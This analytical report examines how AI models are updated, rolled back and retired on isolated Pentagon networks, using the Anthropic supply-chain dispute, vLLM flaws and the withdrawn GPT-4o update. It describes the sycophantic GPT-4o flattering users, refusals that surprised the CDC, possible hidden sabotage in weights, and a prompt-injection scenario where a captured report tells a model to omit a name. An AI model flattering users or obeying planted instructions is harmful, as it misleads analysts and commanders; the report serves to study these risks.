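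Testing therefore gives good evidence against frequent or obvious faults but weak evidence against rare or carefully hidden ones. Anthropic was right that the Pentagon had a real opportunity to check each model, and the government was right that no check could be conclusive. But this limit applies to every supplier's models, so it is a reason for the Pentagon to test all of them harder and restrict what they can do unsupervised, and not much of a reason to exclude only one company.

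### Refusals that come from training

Even without sabotage, a model can fail to do what the military wants because its developer trained it to refuse certain requests. At the July hearing, Harlow cited the CDC's trouble with Claude in 2025 as an example. He said the Pentagon feared the same thing in a situation where the lives of soldiers and civilians could depend on the model's answer.

Anthropic replied that the CDC had not been using Claude Gov. Lin added that nothing in the record indicated the CDC thought the restrictions were malicious or even careless. Ramasamy also said that, apart from the dispute over usage restrictions, government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

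The CDC case is poor evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a model, but it shows how a refusal can surprise a customer. The developer's good intentions don't help someone who needs an answer in the next five minutes. A fix could also take much longer to reach an isolated network than a connected one.

Anthropic's two red lines were separate from these refusals and were part of the usage policy, which Lin called "a purely contractual limit". The D.C. Circuit, however, relied on Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". Both descriptions can be true, because a model may refuse requests that the contract allows and carry out others that the contract forbids. It is not publicly known which military tasks Claude Gov refuses, or whether it would refuse work that crosses either red line.

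The reason for a refusal can also be hard to identify. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. If Anthropic trained a model to refuse such work for that reason, the refusal would be a safety feature, but a user would see the same refusal if the company were imposing its own policy because it disapproved of the work.

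An agency can reduce the risk by asking the developer which kinds of requests a model will refuse, and then testing prompts of each kind. This works better for trained refusals than for tampering, because an honest developer has no reason to hide the refusals. It still depends on the developer knowing how its model will respond, and Lin noted in the order that models can diverge from their trainers' goals.

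### Two laws and two rulings

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government, two to one, on 25 September. The laws they applied define a supply chain risk similarly, but small differences in wording had a large effect on the rulings.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which covers procurement across the federal government |
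| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| The court's reading | The law targets covert, hostile acts | The supplier needs no bad motive |
| Result on the designation | Unlawful | Upheld |

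Lin held that Congress meant § 3252 to cover hidden acts such as hacking. Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms, and in her view a company does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or bargaining stubbornly. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond before the designation. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

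In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains restrictions into the model, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from performing national security work. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

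The summaries differ on how much the possibility of updates mattered to the court. National Law Review reports that the holding rested on training. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the court relied on both Anthropic's training of the model and its theoretical ability to "push updates". The firm's description is misleading about the technology, because Anthropic can't push anything onto a classified network.

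Katsas's wording suggests that he treated training and updates as parts of one argument. Training met the definition of manipulation, but he wrote about what Anthropic "might" do. A deployed model doesn't change, so any new manipulation would have to arrive in a later version. If this reading is right, the court upheld the exclusion largely because of models that Anthropic had not yet delivered.

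The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, the Associated Press reported. The difference between the two laws explains why a company could be a risk under one and not the other, but not why the D.C. Circuit rejected the free speech and due process claims on which Lin had ruled for Anthropic.

The judges also disagreed about what to do when nobody can fully inspect a model. At the May hearing in Washington, Katsas said that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They later held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job. Lin did not accept that this opacity justified singling out Anthropic, because every supplier's model had it. She required evidence specific to Anthropic, and the government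 had little of it.

Lin's approach is more convincing as an account of the risk. The government had no evidence that Anthropic had tampered with any model, and it had dropped the claim that Michael's memorandum mainly relied on. The appeals court's approach is justified instead by the fact that officials, unlike judges, answer for the results of military decisions. An official who waits for proof of tampering may get it only after the model has failed.

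If training a restriction into a model is manipulation under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the definition covers nearly all of the Pentagon's AI suppliers. Every developer trains its models and decides what they should refuse, and OpenAI has said that it won't supply the Pentagon with models that lack safety training. The law also required Hegseth to find, before excluding Anthropic, that the risk was significant, that removal was necessary to protect national security, and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. But these findings leave much to the Secretary's judgment, so a supplier's protection depends heavily on staying on good terms with the department.

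Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the ruling against Anthropic. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall" within the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The summary is probably missing the word "not", because that argument would support the ruling, and she had already criticized Hegseth's decision at the May hearing.

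### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider, or the full D.C. Circuit to hear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority's reading of "manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control" turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reported that Anthropic warned the decision puts US firms at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

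In the latest reported step, the government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon may keep Claude off its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other agencies may still use it.

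A rehearing would probably produce little new evidence about remote access, because the government no longer claims that Anthropic has such access. The remaining dispute is over how much harm a customer may fear from a supplier's next model, and how far judges should second-guess that fear.

### Protection from interference and loss of repair

Isolation protected the Pentagon from interference by Anthropic, but it also prevented the company from repairing Claude. If Ramasamy's account is right, Anthropic could not have disabled the model during an operation or corrected a dangerous fault it discovered that day.

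A remote connection would make repairs faster, but the supplier could also use it to do harm. The Pentagon could require its own approval for every change. A saboteur would then have to get past the testers, but urgent fixes would also have to wait for them. If officials waived the tests in an emergency, they would be relying on the supplier's word when they had the least time to check it.

Hegseth's 30-day rule for the Pentagon favors fast updates, but the government's lawyer told Lin that every new model gave the supplier another opportunity to hide something in it. An agency that accepts new versions quickly has less time to look for tampering. Staying on a version it has tested for months reduces the risk of a bad update, but the agency also keeps every fault that newer versions would have fixed.

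## Fixing or rolling back a faulty model

How long a fault persists depends largely on which part of the system contains it. An ordinary patch can fix a fault in the inference software, the program that loads the weights and answers requests. A weak filter or a badly worded system prompt needs a change of settings. Bad behavior learned in training is in the weights, so the agency needs to install new weights or roll back to an earlier version that is still on the network.

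| Fault | Repair | Connected service | Isolated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in inference software | Patch | The operator downloads and installs it | Someone carries it in, and staff test and install it |
| Weak filter or bad system prompt | New settings or a retrained filter | The developer makes the change for everyone at once | Staff inside can edit settings, but a retrained filter has to come from outside |
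| Bad behavior learned in training | New weights or a rollback | The developer moves everyone to another version | New weights go through the full approval path, and a rollback needs a retained copy |

No public account describes such a repair on a US classified network, so the last column is inferred from how new versions enter these networks.

### Patching the inference software

Many organizations run language models with vLLM, an open-source inference program. On 2 February 2026, a flaw in how it handles images became public. According to NVD, the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, vLLM responded to an invalid image with an error message that contained a memory address from the server. Servers place programs at random positions in memory to make addresses hard for attackers to guess. The leaked address cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about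 eight. The attacker could then use a second flaw, in software that decodes images, to run code on the server. The vLLM flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 for severity in MITRE's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026), and an attacker needs no privileges on the server to exploit it.

Version 0.14.1 of vLLM fixes the flaw, but customers who use a packaged edition had to wait for its vendor. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:3461* (2026), a security advisory for one such package, lists the flaw and is dated 27 February, 25 days after the public record. *RHSA-2026:30089* (2026), which covers a newer line of the same product, is dated 25 June, 143 days after the record.

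The air gap did not cause those waits, and an isolated network would add its own delay. A network that ran the first package and needed another 35 days to bring in the patch would have fixed the flaw on 3 April, 60 days after it became public. It is not known whether any classified network runs vLLM, but every model needs some inference software.

A patch should reach an air-gapped network faster than a new model, because it doesn't change the weights and testers don't have to repeat the whole mission evaluation. They should still rerun some of it, since faults outside the weights can also make a model's answers worse. For example, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses between August and early September 2025.

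Palantir (2023) claims much faster repairs. In a post about meeting the Pentagon's IL6 requirements, the company wrote that Apollo, its update-management software, lets it patch or change a service in 3.5 minutes on average. Palantir's figure is for software services, not model weights, and probably covers only installation, which isn't the slow step.

Until the patch arrives, an administrator can sometimes switch off the part of the software that contains the flaw. The security vendor OX Security advised operators who couldn't update vLLM to consider disabling its video-model feature. If someone tells them about the flaw, staff on an isolated network can do this the same day without bringing in any files. Analysts who use the model to review video lose that function until the patch is installed.

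### Changing a filter or system prompt

A change to the system prompt is the easiest repair to make from inside the network. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep final responses to 100 words or less. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality for two Claude models, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

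On an isolated network, the same repair would mean deleting a sentence or two, which an administrator with permission could do in minutes without bringing anything across the boundary. Finding out that the prompt is at fault would be harder. The network may use a different system prompt from the commercial service, in which case a developer's public warning might not apply to it and would never cover a fault in its own prompt.

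Filters are harder to repair because many are classifiers, small AI models with their own weights. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) explains how the company corrected one that blocked too much. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained it. They then checked that it still caught harmful requests. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. The company presented this as an update to the classifier, not to Fable 5 itself.

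Tightening a filter can take as long as loosening one. In June, after researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic spent about two weeks on the problem and trained a classifier that blocked the technique but also stopped a larger number of harmless coding requests, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

An isolated network would have to wait for that retraining and then for the new classifier to arrive. The files are probably small enough to carry in easily, but someone still has to test and approve them. Meanwhile, the host could make the old classifier stricter by lowering its threshold, but that would block legitimate work along with the dangerous requests.

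Some deployments have no filter to adjust. Claude Gov's monitor can score a prompt for risk but can't block it, so fixing a weakness in those models would require new weights unless the host added its own filter. OpenAI plans to update the classifiers in its classified deployment and expects its safety researchers to "help improve systems over time", but no one has publicly reported an update. In January 2026, Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its own classified clouds, listed better safety guardrails there as future work.

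### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

The best-documented rollback of a major model took place on an internet-connected service. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first report on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

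OpenAI's longer report, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the dates of the episode, which lasted about five days. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched users' reactions for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behavior. On Monday 28 April it started moving users back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems.

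The fault came from training, where OpenAI had combined several changes that looked good separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the company's release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. An agency's evaluators could easily make the same mistake. If they grade a model only on whether it summarizes reports correctly, they may not notice that it has become too willing to agree with the analyst.

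OpenAI used the prompt change as a stopgap and the rollback as the repair. Both were quick because the company controlled the whole service and still had the old version. Retraining would have taken longer, and the company was still testing new fixes when it published its first report. On an isolated network, the prompt change would be just as easy, but the rollback would depend on preparations made before the fault appeared.

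### Known-fault exposure

Most of the avoidable harm from a fault happens after people know about it. Known-fault exposure is the number of days a faulty version stays in use after the fault is known. This exposure is usually longer on an isolated network than in the outside world, though a long release lag can sometimes prevent it entirely.

If users outside an isolated network discover a fault in a new version before it arrives, someone can stop the delivery and the network will never run it. GPT-5.2 reached an isolated network 35 days after release. OpenAI began rolling back its GPT-4o update four days after first releasing it, while a network with a 35-day lag would not have received the update until 29 May.

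The delay helps only if someone acts on news of the fault. If nobody stops the faulty version, it arrives on day 35, when the fault has been public for a month. If the developer releases a fix on day 9 and that also takes 35 days to arrive, the network runs the faulty version until day 44. Those nine days count as known-fault exposure.

Update-management software can help stop a faulty release in transit. Palantir's manual for Apollo describes a "recall", which marks a release as faulty, blocks further installation and moves existing installations to another release. A person can issue a recall, or a vulnerability scanner can trigger one automatically. Palantir's *Recall ranges* describes an open-ended recall that also blocks every later release until the developer publishes one with a fix, which prevents a hurried replacement from reintroducing the fault.

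Palantir installs a separate Apollo hub inside each air-gapped network, according to a company announcement on Business Wire. A recall issued outside the network would presumably have to cross the boundary like any other data. A recall notice is tiny, and a cleared employee could pass on the warning by secure phone, so it could arrive within hours. But someone must be assigned to read the developer's announcements and tell the people inside. It is unclear whether anyone uses Apollo to manage language models on classified networks.

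The warning must also identify the right files. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, all under the same name. An agency that knew only that it had "GPT-4o" couldn't tell whether a warning applied to its copy. If it had kept the fingerprint of its files, it could ask the developer whether it matched the affected version.

Faults that take longer to emerge cause more trouble. Suppose a fault becomes known on day 90 and the developer releases a fix on day 95. Outside users are exposed to the known fault for five days. The fix reaches the isolated network 35 days later, on day 130, so users there are exposed for 40 days.

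Both groups use the faulty version for 95 days, outside users from day 0 to day 95 and users on the isolated network from day 35 to day 130, because the version and its fix both reach the network 35 days late. In general, if the fault becomes known on day D, after the version has reached the network, and the fix comes out on day F and takes L days to arrive there, users are exposed to the known fault for F − D days outside and F − D + L days inside.

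The extra days during which the fault is known matter because adversaries can learn how to exploit it from a public description. That description can also help the agency, because users who hear about the problem can double-check the model's answers or stop using it for certain work. If the news doesn't reach them, they bear the added risk without that benefit.

A fix may also travel faster or slower than the original version. If the agency brings the fix in within 10 days, the network has the faulty version for only 70 days, less time than the outside world did. If a rollback is possible, staff don't need to wait for the fix. The last row of the table assumes that the warning arrives on day 91 and that staff switch versions a day later.

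| Repair | Faulty version out of use | Known-fault exposure | Total days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected service installs the fix | Day 95 | 5 days | 95 |
| Isolated network waits 35 days for the fix | Day 130 | 40 days | 95 |
| Isolated network gets the fix in 10 days | Day 105 | 15 days | 70 |
| Isolated network rolls back | Day 92 | 2 days | 57 |

The rollback cuts the time users are exposed to the known fault from 40 days to two. They then use the older model for 38 days until the corrected one arrives, and lose whatever the newer version did better. For most serious faults, this is better than waiting for the correction, provided the older version doesn't have the same fault.

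### What a rollback needs

To roll back a model, the host first needs a copy of the old weights. In the earlier example these took up one terabyte, so storage is a poor reason to delete them, though a contract or license could require deletion. The host should also keep the old system prompt and filters, because the agency tested the model with them.

Restoring the old inference software along with the old weights could bring back a flaw that a patch had already removed, such as the one in vLLM. Running the old weights on the patched software is safer, but staff should check that this works before they need to roll back.

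The amount of hardware available determines whether switching back interrupts service. The trillion-parameter model in the example needs 13 H100 chips, so keeping both versions ready takes 26. With only 13, staff have to shut down the faulty version before loading the old one from a drive, which takes about half an hour. An office that works during the day can tolerate that interruption, but a command center in the middle of an operation may not be able to.

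After a rollback, other products must still work with the old model, even if the integrator has since adapted them to the new one. Palantir says that Apollo lets developers specify which other services and database formats a release needs, while the people in charge of a network specify when changes are acceptable. Apollo makes only changes that meet all these conditions. This prevents a rollback from breaking something else, but it can block an urgent rollback if nobody has kept the old version compatible.

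An official's approval may be the hardest condition to meet quickly. If the old version's approval ended when the new version came into use, someone has to approve the old one again. A two-week review would move the rollback from day 92 to day 106 and raise known-fault exposure from two days to 16. The agency can avoid this delay with a standing approval, which lets staff return to a named earlier version if a serious fault appears. This should take little work, since officials have already reviewed that version. The approval should expire, though, because people may discover faults in the old version too.

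Whether to roll back a faulty release depends on how serious the problem is. Under Palantir's guidance, if the problem is minor, the operator can keep a recalled release, along with its new functions, until a corrected one appears. For serious performance or security problems, the guidance suggests allowing a downgrade even though users lose those functions. Operators can also freeze all version changes. By the same reasoning, an operator can keep a language model that formats tables badly but should roll back one that invents sources in intelligence reports.

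### Whether isolation makes slow repairs tolerable

Defenders of slow updates can argue convincingly that some software flaws are less dangerous when few attackers can reach the model. Anyone on the internet can send an image to a public server with the vLLM flaw, but on a classified network the attacker needs access to the network or a way to get a file onto it. An attacker outside the network also can't read the error message that leaks the address, and without that address the number of guesses goes back up to 4 billion. An agency could reasonably disable the affected feature and wait for the patch.

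The argument is weaker against insiders, whom the air gap doesn't stop. Debian's *CVE-2026-22807* describes another vLLM flaw, which made some versions run code hidden in a model's folder when the server started. An attacker needed only to change that folder and didn't have to send the model any requests. On an isolated network, an employee who prepares model files but isn't allowed to control the server could have used the flaw to run commands on it. Few people have that access, though, and checking signatures before each start would catch many such changes.

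Hostile material can also enter inside ordinary documents. Intelligence agencies collect files from adversaries and load them onto classified networks for analysis, so an adversary can prepare a file hoping someone will feed it to a model. GCVE (2026) describes a flaw in older versions of vLLM that let a specially made single-pixel image crash the whole server when it was running a certain type of vision model. A planted image could stop the service each time an analyst opened the file, and the attacker wouldn't need to see any reply.

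Text can do subtler damage, because language models sometimes follow instructions in a document as if the user had written them. A captured report could contain a sentence telling the model to leave a name out of its summary. Malware scanners at the boundary look for harmful code, so they could miss an instruction written in ordinary prose. If researchers publish a phrasing that works especially well against one version, an adversary could put it into documents that an agency is likely to collect during the 40 days of known-fault exposure. The adversary might never learn whether it worked, which makes such attacks less attractive but doesn't prevent them.

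Isolating a network does not prevent model errors that occur without an attacker. The sycophantic GPT-4o would have been just as agreeable on a classified network. Suppose an analyst wrongly suspects that a convoy is carrying weapons and asks the model whether the evidence supports this. A model trained to please might agree, and the mistake could go into a report that commanders rely on. Each day that a fix or rollback is delayed is another day when this could happen.

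An agency therefore shouldn't treat every repair as equally urgent. A software flaw that an attacker can exploit only by reading the server's replies can often wait for the next scheduled transfer, especially if the affected feature is switched off. A model that misleads its users needs fixing sooner. If the agency has no earlier version to return to, it has to stop using the model for the work where its errors would do the most harm.

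## Retiring a version and removing a supplier

Agencies eventually stop using every version of a model, even those they keep for rollback. On an isolated network, this may happen long after the developer has moved to newer versions, or suddenly, because officials are in a dispute with the developer.

### Withdrawal, end of hosting and removal

A version can end when the developer stops offering it, the host stops serving it, or the agency orders its staff and contractors to stop using it.

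| Ending | Who decides | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Developer | New deliveries, and use on the developer's own service | Use of copies that other hosts or agencies already hold |
| End of hosting | Host | Use by every agency on that host's service | Use on other hosts' machines |
| Removal order | Agency | That agency's use, once people carry out the order | Use by other agencies |

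Even connected services can retire the same model at very different times. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 but kept it available to companies that build their own products on its models. On Azure Government, Microsoft's unclassified cloud for US agencies, the model is due to run until 15 May 2027, according to Microsoft's retirement schedule. The different dates also confuse customers. In February, Patel (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum whether GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT that month would break a product that used the model through Azure. It would not, because Azure was not due to retire the model until 31 March.

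On a commercial model's retirement date, the company changes a setting on a service it runs. After that date, Microsoft's Azure Government returns "410 Gone", the standard web error for something permanently removed, to every request for the model. A copy inside an isolated network keeps working because the change never reaches it and the weights don't expire unless the developer built in an end date.

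### What a retired model loses

A retired model still runs, but the developer no longer fixes it. The only fix for a fault in its weights is to move to the successor version, so an agency that keeps the old version has to work around the fault.

The software around the model becomes a problem more slowly. Programmers who maintain inference software test it mainly with current models and may eventually drop support for older designs. If a security patch comes only in a release that no longer runs the old model, the agency has to choose between the patch and the model. New chips can force a similar choice. The agency could freeze the model, software and hardware together, but it would then keep every flaw in the software too.

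Expertise also disappears as the engineers who trained the version move to newer ones. A few years later, an official who asks why it misreads a certain kind of document may find that nobody remembers.

The license might also end, leaving the agency with files it can run but has no right to use. The published terms for classified deployments don't show whether an agency may keep using a version that its developer has retired.

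### Microsoft's dates for Azure Government

Microsoft's retirement dates for models in Azure Government are the closest public evidence of how a host retires models for agencies. That cloud is unclassified and has no air gap, so the dates are only weak evidence about isolated networks. Some are earlier than Microsoft's commercial retirement dates, and others are later.

| Model | Commercial retirement | Azure Government retirement | Difference |
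|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (version 0513), single-region service | 31 March 2026 | 31 March 2026 | None |
| GPT-4o (version 0513), multi-region service or reserved capacity | 1 October 2026 | 31 March 2026 | 184 days earlier |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (version 0125) | 14 November 2025 | 15 February 2026 | 93 days later |

The GPT-4o dates come from Microsoft's page on Azure Government models. The evidence for the GPT-3.5 Turbo dates is weaker because they come from an unrelated website's copy of an older Microsoft page, and Microsoft's later page no longer includes them.

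Microsoft's policy may explain the later date. The company normally retires a model 18 months after its commercial launch and uses the same date for Azure Government. But it promises agencies at least 30 days with both the old model and its replacement, and keeps the old model available longer if the replacement arrives late. The older page gives 16 January 2026 as the upgrade date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, exactly 30 days before its retirement. Microsoft doesn't follow the 18-month rule strictly. Its May 2026 schedule kept GPT-4.1 on Azure Government until October 2027, 30 months after release.

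Thirty days is a short time to test a replacement. Grading the mission evaluation in the earlier example would take one specialist nearly seven weeks. Microsoft offers the replacement on its commercial cloud about 90 days before the old model retires, so an agency could start testing there, but only with prompts that contain nothing sensitive.

Agencies that do nothing when a model version retires may get a different model or none at all. When GPT-4o (0513) retired, Microsoft automatically moved customers on its standard services to GPT-4.1 wherever it had a matching offer. Customers with reserved capacity had to move themselves or their requests would fail. An automatic move avoids an outage, but an agency's products may then run on a model it hasn't tested with them.

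An agency may be unable to return to an old version. In 2025 Microsoft wrote that it intended to support only one version of a given model at a time on its Azure Government clouds, apart from a 30-day overlap. An agency that found a fault in the new version after the overlap ended would have no earlier version to return to. Microsoft also reserved the right to retire a model in an emergency if the model had security or compliance problems.

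Microsoft does not appear to publish a retirement schedule for its Secret and Top Secret clouds, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 18-month rule applies there. If it does, GPT-5.2, which Microsoft made available on those clouds in January (Microsoft, 2026), would be retired around June 2027.

If a version is retired 18 months (about 548 days) after its commercial launch, slow delivery shortens its useful life. A version that arrives 35 days after launch can serve for 513 days, but one that arrives after 420 days, as GPT-4 did, has only 128 left. An agency might spend much of that time testing the model and adapting its products, and then have to start on the next one.

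### The order to remove Claude

The removal of Claude from the Pentagon's systems is the best-documented case of replacing a model on classified networks. Claude was removed under the supply chain designation, not because of its age. National Law Review explained that the designation remained in force after the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

Agencies with connected services acted almost at once. On 27 February, the day of President Trump's order, the General Services Administration announced the immediate suspension of all Anthropic models on its shared AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Homeland Security officials ordered firewall blocks against Anthropic's tools, but a firewall at the edge of a network would not block a model running inside it.

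The Pentagon gave itself six months, then moved the deadline twice.

| Order (2026) | Issued by | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth | 27 August |
| 5 or 6 March | Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer | Early September |
| 2 April | Davies | 29 September |

The court dates Davies' first memo 5 March, while CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates it 6 March. She gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. Contractors had to stop using them on Pentagon work by the same deadline. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reported that her second memo was almost identical but no longer described Anthropic as an unacceptable supply chain risk. It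 also restarted the 180 days.

Passing the order down took much of that time. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on 21 May. The Air Force Research Laboratory sent its contractors a formal notice on 9 July, 98 days into the 180-day period, although some contractors had heard earlier. The notice gave them until 1 August to find every use of Anthropic's products and until 1 September to remove them.

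Finding every use is hard because software companies build on each other's products. A contractor may not know that a tool it licenses sends some of its work to Claude. Breaking Defense noted that even taking an accurate inventory could be complex.

Davies also allowed use to continue past the deadline "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The work had to be critical to a national security operation with no viable alternative, and only Davies could approve an exemption. It is not publicly known whether she approved any.

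Michael gave his estimate of about 90% on 10 September and said the rest of the classified work would move by the end of the month, Vincent reported. Michael did not say whether he was counting systems, users or requests, and the last 10% may well have been the hardest to move.

On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order, an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The official did not say when the use had stopped. The BBC's sources said the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran.

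Their account is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". The sources described Claude as embedded in Maven, though the report doesn't state outright that it was still there in the final week. Some offices may have kept access after Palantir moved most of the work, or Michael may have been too optimistic. The sources contradicting him were former officials and contractors, several of them anonymous, and he was an official with a stake in the answer. Nobody has published records that would settle the question.

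### What had to be rebuilt

Replacing the model itself was apparently the easy part. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir as saying it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones", and puts the time at minutes. That estimate excludes the work of getting a replacement onto the network and approved.

Replacing Claude in Maven required much more than swapping in another model. Maven used many prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). One source told the reporters, Jeans and Stone, that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. For example, a workflow might take a drone image, ask the model to list the vehicles in it and pass the list to another program. If the new model formats the list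 differently, the next program may fail or, worse, misread it without an error message.

The replacements also had to pass security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, expected to need more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing replacement models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June.

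Offices moved at different speeds. On 17 March, Stanley said that operations in Iran still relied on Anthropic's products. Three days later, a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that his service would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*).

Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months* reports that Defense Department users estimated that the whole job could take far longer, up to 18 months, because they would have to retrain tools, rebuild integrations and revalidate the systems that relied on Claude. Brandsit's *How much does AI replacement cost?* reports secondhand that Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, put recertification alone at 12 to 18 months.

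The department finished in about seven months. The estimates may have been too high, or an order from the top may have moved the work ahead of everything else. Officials may also have shortened the reviews, or people may have stopped using Claude before they finished rebuilding what depended on it. The seven months show how fast the Pentagon can move users, but it has published nothing about the tests that the replacements passed, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly it checked the new models.

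### Whether Claude was updated during the phase-out

At least one new Anthropic model reached Pentagon staff after the ban. A BBC source said that employees used the company's tools, including its Mythos models, throughout the dispute. Anthropic announced Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work on 7 April, more than a month after Hegseth's order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos.

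None of these sources specifies whether Mythos was on an isolated network, and there is no public evidence that the Claude model in Maven changed after February. Hegseth's order allowed updates in principle, since it required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the government move to another supplier. But a new Claude model would have needed a full round of testing, and officials had little reason to spend weeks testing a product they were about to remove.

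The model in Maven may therefore have been a year old by the final deadline. This assumes Maven received nothing newer than Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, the latest Claude model with a published arrival date on a classified network. Its commercial counterpart came out on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the deadline.

### How users judged the replacements

The favorable assessment of the replacements comes from Michael, the official in charge of the change, who ranked ChatGPT above Claude and told reporters that the transition had "been great". He published no test results or survey, and he would have found it hard to say publicly that the military had moved to something worse.

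Earlier accounts of the alternatives to Claude were less favorable. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that, before the order, an official had conceded that the other companies' models were "just behind" for specialized government work. In March, Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that Pentagon staff and contractors called Claude superior to the alternatives. Some were deliberately slow to stop using it, and others were preparing to return to it once the dispute ended. Brandsit reported that users found Grok inconsistent.

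Both sides could be right, because the models changed in the meantime. At Epoch AI's rate of about 15 points a year, the best public models gained seven or eight points between March and September. If nobody had updated the Claude in Maven, its users were comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude. Their preference would then be good evidence for updating models, but only a weak indication of which company makes the better one.

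### Keeping old versions or forcing them out

The case for keeping an old version is that people know how it behaves. Earlier test results still apply, and so does what users have learned from experience. Scientific American described operators who, after months with Claude, knew which answers to double-check. Kahn worried that people would trust Claude's replacement too much early in the transition, checking for Claude's mistakes when the new model made different ones.

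An old version is also useful when an office needs consistent results over time. Suppose analysts use a model to rate intercepted messages as hostile or harmless. If the share rated hostile jumps in the month the model changes, they can't tell whether the adversary or the model caused the jump unless they run both models on the same messages for a while.

The strongest reason to force a version out is that its faults accumulate. Nobody corrects them, and attackers have more time to find and share ways to exploit them. The model also falls behind newer ones. If the frontier advances 15 points a year, a version that was the best available at its release would trail by about 22 points when it reached Microsoft's 18-month limit, which is more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

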